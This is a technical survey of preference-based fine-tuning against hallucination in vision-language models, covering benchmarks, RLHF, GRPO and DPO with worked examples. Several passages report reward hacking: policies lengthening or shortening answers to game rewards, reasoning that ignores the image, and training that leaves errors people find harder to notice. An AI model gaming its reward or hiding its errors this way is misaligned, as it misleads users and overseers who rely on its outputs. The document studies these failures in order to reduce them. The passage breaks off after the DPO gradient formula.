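# Preference-based fine-tuning against hallucination: RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO compared

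## Hallucination in vision-language models and the basics of preference training

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as input alongside text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. The models' answers are fluent but sometimes state things the picture does not support. This fault is called multimodal hallucination, a term that also covers unsupported statements about video or audio input. It has been common from the start. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check 146 answers from each of several models. Even GPT-4V, then OpenAI's strongest vision model, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers.

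Preference-based fine-tuning, one family of remedies, continues a model's training on judgements of good and bad answers. Four training objectives are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network to score answers, then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without the second network. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also learns from pairs, but aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

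### How an image becomes text

Most vision-language models have three parts, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, set out. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors. A connector then maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the results are called image tokens. The language model takes the image tokens together with the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) and produces an answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

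$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v, q)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. The image is only one of the things the next token depends on, and the words already written, or what the language model learned from text, can outweigh it.

The balance of training data makes this more likely. LLaVA, an early open model, learned to connect a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the more than 100 million examples in one text-only training collection.

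### Why models describe what is not there

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured the influence of the language side before today's models existed. It compared the mistakes of captioning systems with the predictions of two simpler models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. One system captioned a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The word-only model ranked "fork" first for that position, while the image-only model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The researchers then removed parts of one captioner step by step, and the versions that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to those of the word-only model.

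Vision-language models often hallucinate objects that are common or that usually appear alongside what is in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on MSCOCO, a large set of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In photographs of dining tables, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often accompany a dining table. These shares partly reflect how often the models name common objects at all. Yu and colleagues' test is more informative because it compares hallucination rates for the same objects across all images and within one type of scene. For ten objects typical of living rooms, the rate for LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, rose from 25.2% overall to 41.8% in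 living rooms, and GPT-4V's rose from 8.2% to 19.4%.

The image can also lose influence because the model receives too little visual information. When Rohrbach and colleagues replaced a captioner's location-by-location image features with a single summary of the picture, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 14.2% to 25.7%. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) list information lost in the vision encoder and attention that drifts from the image tokens during generation among the suspected causes of hallucination. They found that invented objects cluster in the middle and later parts of answers, which fits drifting attention and accumulating error equally well. Errors can accumulate because each false word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Rohrbach and colleagues saw this in one captioner, whose invented cat led to an invented chair.

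Ordinary training also causes hallucinations. Sun and colleagues point out that whoever writes the example answers does not know what the model can extract from the image. If an answer mentions a detail that the encoder missed, training the model to produce it teaches the model to guess. Careless image processing has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues note that random cropping can cut an object out of a training image while the caption still mentions it.

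Newer models hallucinate much less, but they still do it. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited photographs so that the right answer to a yes/no question flipped, and gave credit only when a model was right about both the original and the edited version. LLaVA-1.5 got 31% of the pairs right, GPT-5 73% and Qwen3-VL 78%. They also asked questions that no image could settle, such as the name of a car's owner, and scored models out of 100 for expressing uncertainty. GPT-5 scored 39 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. Across the models they compared, better language models mainly reduced co-occurrence errors, and higher image resolution mainly reduced confusion between look-alikes. These links are suggestive at best, because many of the comparisons involve only two or three models that differ in several ways.

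### Errors of object, attribute and relation

Researchers commonly sort hallucinations into three kinds, all defined in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025). An object error names an object that is not in the image. An attribute error gives a visible object the wrong property, such as its colour, number or action. A relation error misstates the relationship between objects; *GLSim* (2025) gives the example of a cat described as "sitting on a table" when it is under the table.

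How common each kind of hallucination appears depends on how it is measured. Of the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected from human annotators, 41.2% concerned objects and 20.3% positions. Another 31.8% concerned numbers, other attributes and actions, which are all attribute errors under the definition above. But on Wang and colleagues' direct questions whose true answer was no, LLaVA-1.5 did better on absent objects (71.5% correct) than on contact between objects (60.2%) or attributes (51.0%). A method that removes invented objects may therefore leave many other hallucinations in place.

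### The terms of preference training

A vision-language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning before any preference training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and raises the probability of each of their tokens, but it includes no examples of what to avoid. Yu and colleagues blame hallucination largely on this lack of negative examples, which preference training provides.

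In preference training, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ given an input $x$, which here is the image and question together. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same input, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser").

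Two quantities track what training does to a pair. The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer's log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$. The policy and reference model are identical before training, so all log-ratios and margins start at zero.

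One example is enough for all four objectives. The model is given a photograph of a dog on a beach and asked to describe it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Caption | Mark | Log-ratio | Probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog runs along a beach" | chosen | +2 | about 7.4 times as high |
| "A dog and a child run along a beach" | rejected | −3 | about one twentieth |

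The margin is $2 - (-3) = 5$. Because the logarithms are natural, the odds of the true caption against the false one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Which caption is now more probable also depends on the odds under the reference model. The margin also doesn't show whether the policy used the photograph to tell the captions apart, since training can widen it even if the policy ignores the image.

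To get from pairs to a training signal, most methods need an assumption about what a preference means. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

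Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both does not change it.

### The shared goal

A policy that chases reward alone tends to go wrong, because any practical measure of reward is imperfect. Sun and colleagues describe the result, known as reward hacking, as high scores that do not bring better answers in the judgement of people. The standard safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The goal is then to find the policy that maximises

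$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for distance from the starting point, weighted by $\beta$, a positive number that the developer picks. Because the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, the whole expression equals the average of $r(x, y) - \beta\,h(y)$, which is each answer's reward minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio. In the example, the chosen caption has a log-ratio of 2, so its reward falls by 0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 2 when $\beta$ is 1. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from its starting point for a modest gain in reward, while a large one keeps it close to that starting point, including its hallucinations.

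RLHF optimizes this objective directly. DPO rewrites it as a loss on pairs, and IPO and KTO change how preferences or labels enter it. All four keep the reference model and a parameter that acts as $\beta$.

### What the common tests count

Five tests recur in the experiments. All have defects, but each counts something definite.

**CHAIR** (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from Rohrbach and colleagues. It compares the objects that a caption names with those in the image, going by MSCOCO's object labels and by captions that people wrote. It has a version per object and a version per caption:

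$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR counts only MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, and a list of synonyms maps other words onto them. In the rejected caption, "dog" counts as a dog and "child" as a person, while "beach" is not on the list. One of the two objects is absent from the photograph, so CHAIR per object is 1/2. That one caption contains a hallucination, so CHAIR per caption is 1/1. The chosen caption scores zero on both. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the metric, applying it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

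**Object HalBench** makes the same comparison for long descriptions. The version that Yu and colleagues introduced to preference training uses eight differently worded prompts for a detailed description, which makes the result more stable. The response-level rate is the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, and the mention-level rate is the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated. LLaVA-1.5 scores 46.3% at the response level and 22.6% at the mention level.

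**POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), by Li and colleagues, replaces descriptions with questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?". Each of 500 images gets six questions, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from a random draw, the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or the objects that most often appear with those in the image ("adversarial"). For the dog on the beach, an adversarial question might ask about a person. The main score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's yes answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects it confirms). A model that always answers yes gets an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. The original LLaVA came close to this, answering yes to 99% of the adversarial questions. Qwen3-VL reaches an F1 of 85.8 on them, according to *SHIELD* (2025).

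**MMHal-Bench**, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and things absent from the image. Each question is about a different image. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one and a list of the image's contents, then rates it from 0 to 6 for both informativeness and freedom from hallucination. Papers usually report the average rating and the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

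**AMBER**, by Wang and colleagues, covers 1,004 images and needs no language model as judge. Its annotations span 337 kinds of object, background included. For descriptions it reports four figures:

- *CHAIR* is the share of mentioned objects that are absent.
- *Cover* is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.
- *Hal* is the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object.
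- *Cog* is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of things a person might wrongly expect in that image.

Suppose the annotators list dog, beach, sea and sky as present in the example photograph, and child as a likely hallucination. The rejected caption mentions three objects, one of them absent, so its CHAIR is now 1/3. Its Cover is 2/4, its Hal is 1 and its Cog is 1/3. The chosen caption has the same Cover and scores zero on the other three metrics. AMBER also includes about 14,000 yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. It computes their F1 score with "no" as the positive class, whereas POPE uses "yes".

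## RLHF: train a reward model, then optimise against it

Sun and colleagues, who first applied RLHF to a vision-language model, describe three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which produces the model used as both the starting policy and the reference model. The second is training a reward model on preference pairs, and the third is reinforcement learning.

### The reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a different output. The original gives a probability for each possible next token. The copy takes the image, the question and a finished answer, and gives a single number. Developers train it by minimising the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability:

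$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "A dog runs along a beach" and 0.2 to the caption that adds a child. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the true caption is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so pairs that the model already orders correctly with high confidence hardly change the model.

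With this loss, the reward model learns whatever distinguishes the answers people chose from those they rejected. These differences can include length or tone as well as truth, because the loss does not define hallucination.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The third stage needs no further preference labels. The policy answers a question about an image, the reward model scores the answer, and the KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio. In the example, the log-ratios are +2 for the true caption and −3 for the false one. With $\beta = 0.1$, their penalised rewards are $1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$ and $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. The true caption's is still higher, so training shifts probability to it from the false one. The penalised rewards would be equal if the log-ratios differed by 10, because the penalty would then cancel the 1.0 difference in reward.

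An answer is a sequence of sampled words, so developers can't simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Most early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The current policy generates a batch of answers.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the KL penalty applies token by token.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates from each unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ of a token measures how much better the answer turned out than this estimate.
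4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

The update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. Clipping therefore limits how far one noisy batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

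The error in the false caption is the phrase "and a child". PPO can concentrate the penalty on those words only if the value model's estimate drops there, which requires the value model to have learned to detect that the photograph shows no child.

### What a separate reward makes possible

Advocates of RLHF first point out that the policy learns from its own current answers. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Saying Less* that this exposes the mistakes the policy makes now. If it stops inventing children and starts inventing boats, the next batch of answers will contain boats and the reward model can penalise them, whereas a fixed set of pairs would still be about invented children. Sun and colleagues add that reinforcement learning could teach a model to express uncertainty instead of guessing.

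A reward model can also score answers that nobody has labelled. For LLaVA-RLHF, people chose between answers to about 10,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then used about 72,000 prompts.

Developers can also give the reward model information that the policy won't have when it is deployed, such as a human-written caption, an answer key or a list of the objects in the image. They can add rules to the reward as well, such as a penalty for length.

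### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). They first improved the supervised stage by adding about 122,000 examples based on human annotation (yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions) to 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations.

The preference pairs came from 10,000 held-out conversations, with alternative final answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. Crowdworkers picked the answer with fewer hallucinations, using helpfulness only to break ties. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

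Preliminary runs led to reward hacking. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it shared that model's weakness at reading images and sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. If the policy and the reward model both mistake driftwood for a child, the reward model gives the false caption a high score and training reinforces the mistake.

The remedy, factual augmentation, adds text to the reward model's input. For MSCOCO photographs, this text was the image's five human-written captions. For multiple-choice questions, it was written explanations of the right answer. If the captions mention a dog but no child, and the response describes a child, the reward model can detect the invention by comparing the texts. Because captions leave out a lot, this works better for blatant inventions than for errors of detail.

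Sun and colleagues also set some rewards by rule. A correct choice on a question with a known answer earned 2 points, and an unfinished answer lost 8. Most long answers also lost points, because RLHF tends to lengthen answers and the longer ones contained more hallucinations. For example, a detailed description of 224 tokens lost 10 points.

They tested the resulting model on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-Bench mostly measures general helpfulness. GPT-4 rates the model's answers and those of a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the model's rating as a percentage of the text-only GPT-4's rating.

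| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench rating (0–6) | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76% | 76.0 |
| with better supervised data | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% | 82.7 |
| with RLHF as well | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% | 81.5 |
| LLaVA 13B | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84% | 77.1 |
| with better supervised data | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% | 82.8 |
| with RLHF as well | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% | 81.9 |

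Reinforcement learning raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 8 to 10 points, but it did not lower the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench at either model size. The falls in that rate came from improved supervised data. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a difference of one or two points amounts to one or two answers and is best read as no change. The small rise in the MMHal-Bench rating reflects more informative answers. On POPE, the 7B model answered yes less often after RLHF (41.8%, down from 47.1%), and its F1 fell slightly.

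This is less impressive than the paper's headline claim of a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines". That figure roughly matches the increase from the original 7B LLaVA (1.55) to the 13B LLaVA-RLHF (2.53). InstructBLIP-13B, a competing model, scored 2.14.

Factual augmentation improved on plain RLHF. With a 7B policy and a 13B reward model, plain RLHF reached 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench but stayed at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, the same score as after supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy had learned to earn higher rewards with longer answers instead of more truthful ones. The augmented version reached 94.1 and 2.1, but it also included the reward for correct choices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

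Sun and colleagues also tried the same reward model without reinforcement learning, using it to filter LLaVA's supervised data and then training on what remained. LLaVA-Bench rose by less than one point, and the other scores barely changed. They suggest that filtering may have helped so little because it gives the model no negative feedback on its own hallucinations, or because the reward model was not good enough.

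Yu and colleagues report that RLHF-V outperformed LLaVA-RLHF with fewer labels, using 1,400 annotated samples. Despite its name, RLHF-V uses a form of DPO.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

A single score for a whole answer gives little information about where the answer went wrong. If one sentence in a ten-sentence description mentions an invented object, a low score penalises all ten sentences unless the value model identifies the faulty one.

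Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, gave PPO a separate reward for each part of an answer. They first sampled answers from the model and split them into sub-sentences. ChatGPT then broke each sub-sentence into minimal claims about objects, attributes and relations, and LLaVA-1.5 checked every claim against the image. From these labels they trained three reward models, one for each kind of error. During PPO, the last token of each sub-sentence received the reward

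$$r = -\,(w_o f_o + w_a f_a + w_r f_r)$$

where $f_o$, $f_a$ and $f_r$ are the three models' outputs for object, attribute and relation errors, and the $w$'s are weights. Take the caption "A dog runs along a beach, and a child follows it". If the reward models work, the first half incurs no penalty. The second half incurs one for the absent child and another for the false relation.

FGAIF, which uses the same 7B architecture as LLaVA-RLHF, hallucinated in 36% of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 67% without reinforcement learning and 60% with a single reward model for the whole answer, also trained on AI labels. Of the three rewards, removing the object reward raised the rate most, to 56%. The difference on CHAIR was much smaller, with invented objects in 6.2% of captions, compared with 7.0% without reinforcement learning. FGAIF's captions were about as long as LLaVA-RLHF's, so brevity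 does not explain its lead over that model.

This is good evidence that more specific feedback helps, but not that the division into parts is responsible, because the single-reward version also lacked the separation by kind of error. The method also uses a model that itself hallucinates to label hallucinations. Jing and Du reply that checking one short claim is easier than writing a description and produces fewer errors.

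### GRPO and rewards checked against the image

In 2025 and 2026, much of the work moved away from learned reward models. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Developers of recent multimodal models still often combine such rules with rewards from preference models.

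The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, give the standard formula, here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

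$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four captions for the beach photograph. Three are true and earn 1, while one mentions the child and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each true caption has an advantage of +0.58 and the false one has −1.73. The update then works as in PPO, with clipping and a KL penalty. If all four captions are true, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

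GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This suits a mathematics problem with one final answer, but a long description can mix accurate and hallucinated claims, and GRPO rewards or penalises them all alike, which is the problem FGAIF was designed to solve.

For descriptions, the obvious rule is a hallucination metric. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, point out that a reward of one minus CHAIR invites the policy to name fewer objects. They replaced it with an F1 score over objects, which also falls when a caption leaves out something in the image. If the beach photograph contains a dog, a beach, the sea and the sky, the two rewards compare as follows:

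| Caption | One minus CHAIR | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog" | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| "A dog runs along a beach" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "A dog and a child run along a beach" | 0.67 | 0.57 |

F1 ranks the fuller true caption first, as intended. But it also ranks the caption with the invented child above "A dog", so a policy can offset a false object by naming more real ones.

Nguyen and colleagues used this reward and PPO to train InstructBLIP, an older model. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while the share of real objects mentioned hardly changed, from 71.3% to 70.2%. The reward and the test used the same kind of object annotation, which makes it easier to achieve a large gain on that test.

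Long and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, and combined an image-checked reward with credit for parts of an answer. They marked each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 photographs. Another vision-language model did the marking, and people checked random samples for every kind of object until they found no more errors. During training, a program looks up the objects that each sub-sentence mentions:

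- A sub-sentence with any absent object receives a penalty, however many real objects it also names.
- One with no listed object receives a small penalty, to discourage empty phrases.
- Otherwise the reward depends on how many real objects the sub-sentence mentions, and new ones count for more than repeated ones.

The reward applies only to the tokens of that sub-sentence. The method, called SCAPO, uses these rewards directly as advantages, so it needs neither a value model nor a comparison within a group.

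| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After SCAPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| AMBER, mentioned objects that are absent | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| AMBER, present objects mentioned | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| The 160 kinds of object, mentioned ones that are absent | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| The 160 kinds of object, present ones mentioned | 50.5% | 69.6% |

Most of the gain is in coverage rather than in reduced hallucination. On AMBER, the model mentions far more of what is in the picture at almost the same error rate.

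The same labels gave much worse results with the standard algorithms GRPO and DAPO. Long and colleagues score captions by the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage. On AMBER, the untrained model scored 76.5 and SCAPO 82.8, but GRPO scored 69.9 and DAPO 61.1. The GRPO and DAPO models had become more accurate by stating fewer facts. When asked for detailed descriptions, the untrained model stated about 42 separate facts per answer, compared with 32 after GRPO and 24 after DAPO.

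Changing the reward for the whole answer did not fix this. Penalising only hallucination cut the share of absent objects to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding the combined score instead raised coverage, but also raised the share of absent objects to 17%. The F1 reward in the table of captions has this weakness because naming more real objects can make up for naming false ones.

Rewarding short answers that match a key has had smaller effects on descriptions. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used DAPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images, rewarding correct answers. The share of its captions with an invented object fell from 33.4% to 30.4%. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the share fell only from 29.6% to 28.8%.

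Other designs check the answer against the image. *VCap* (2026) compares a caption with a reference caption, then checks every disagreement against the image. A missing fact counts against the policy only if the image supports it, so mistakes in the reference do not affect the reward. *VES-RFT* rewards a model for sensitivity to visual evidence, which it measures by comparing passes with and without the image. On a 7B LLaVA model, this lowered CHAIR per caption by 12.8 points.

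### Cost, instability and exploitable rewards

The most common criticism of RLHF is that it needs a lot of compute and memory. PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In the 7B version of LLaVA-RLHF, the reward and value models each had 13 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the finished model. PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training.

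Much of this overhead is avoidable. Sun and colleagues fitted all four networks onto one GPU by training only small add-on matrices. Nguyen and colleagues used one frozen network for the policy, value model and reference model, with trainable additions of about 0.01% of its size. Their training took about a day on eight GPUs. GRPO drops the value model, though it needs several answers per prompt. SCAPO replaces repeated calls to a judge with a lookup table. The remaining overhead is generating answers, which any method that learns from the model's current output must do.

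The causes of instability are harder to identify. In PPO, the policy and the value model change at the same time, and the main reward comes only at the end of an answer. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those the reward model was trained on. The KL penalty helps because it gives feedback at every token. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted its weight during training to hold the divergence near a target and saw no collapse, but they trained each model only once. According to *VisionThink* (2025), GRPO makes training more stable and needs less computation. But finer rewards do not guarantee stability. When Long and colleagues assigned credit by object instead of by sub-sentence, training became erratic, and hallucination rose along with coverage.

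The most serious objection to RLHF is that policies exploit flaws in the reward, and they still do when a rule replaces the reward model. LLaVA-RLHF's early reward model favoured long answers, and penalties for invented objects have favoured short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem in multimodal models partly to sparse feedback and partly to language shortcuts that bypass the image.

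Zhang and colleagues found an example of the second cause. They replaced every training image with a blank one, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy on normal test problems still improved. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore reinforce reasoning that does not use the image.

The usual remedy is to put more information into the reward. Factual augmentation was an early version, and the survey describes a recent one, ContextRL, that gives the reward model complete reference solutions. SCAPO's labels serve the same purpose. This closes particular loopholes, but only for what the added information covers. SCAPO's table lists 160 kinds of object but not their colours, positions or actions, so a policy could match the table and still get all of those wrong.

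Optimisation may also leave behind the errors that people find hardest to notice. Pang and colleagues showed ten people false sentences from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's image descriptions, 100 from each version of the model, and asked whether each matched the image. People caught 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% after DAPO. The researchers then changed the reward to penalise wrong answers more heavily on questions that people had found hard to check. After training with this reward, people caught 77%, and the model's accuracy on the hard-to-check questions was 65%, against 57% after plain DAPO. The detection test covered only one model and a few judges, so its result is preliminary. If it holds up, preference labels may miss these errors too, because annotators cannot mark down a hallucination they do not notice.

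## DPO: learn directly from pairs of answers

In RLHF, developers train a reward model on preference pairs, use it to train the policy and then set it aside. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the policy can learn from the pairs without a reward model. The DPO loss has the same form as the loss used to train a reward model, but it trains the policy itself. Training needs only two networks, the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training. Much of the work on multimodal hallucination since late 2023 uses this loss or a variant of it.

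### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the goal that RLHF also pursues, a high reward at a small KL divergence. For a single input, that means maximising the average of $r(x, y) - \beta\,h(y)$ over the policy's answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right]$$

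Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction. The denominator is then the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. These products do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$, the partition function, gives a proper distribution:

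$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x, y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

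In the beach example, the reward model scored the true caption 1.2 and the one with the child 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by $e^{12}$ and $e^{2}$ before dividing by $Z(x)$. The odds of the true caption against the false one rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The log-ratios then differ by 10, at which point the KL penalty cancels the difference in reward.

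Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is thus $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus an amount that depends only on the input. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both captions answer the same question about the same photograph, so they share one $Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two log-ratios. The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible:

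$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta\,h(y)$ an implicit reward because it replaces the reward model's score from the earlier loss.

Writing the reward this way loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the input lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that each such family of rewards includes one of the form $\beta\,h(y)$. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model is right and there are enough pairs to determine the rewards. A few thousand pairs about photographs are too few, so many different policies can fit them equally well.

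The original tests of DPO used only text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the evidence for using it on images comes from later work. In one test, a classifier for positive film reviews served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method earned at a given distance from the reference model. DPO earned more than PPO at every distance, even when PPO had access to the classifier. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than a human-written summary about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time.

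### What one update does

Before training, the margin is zero, the predicted probability of the right preference is one half, and the loss is 0.693. At the example's margin of 5, with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ and the loss is 0.474.

The gradient shows where the pressure falls:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

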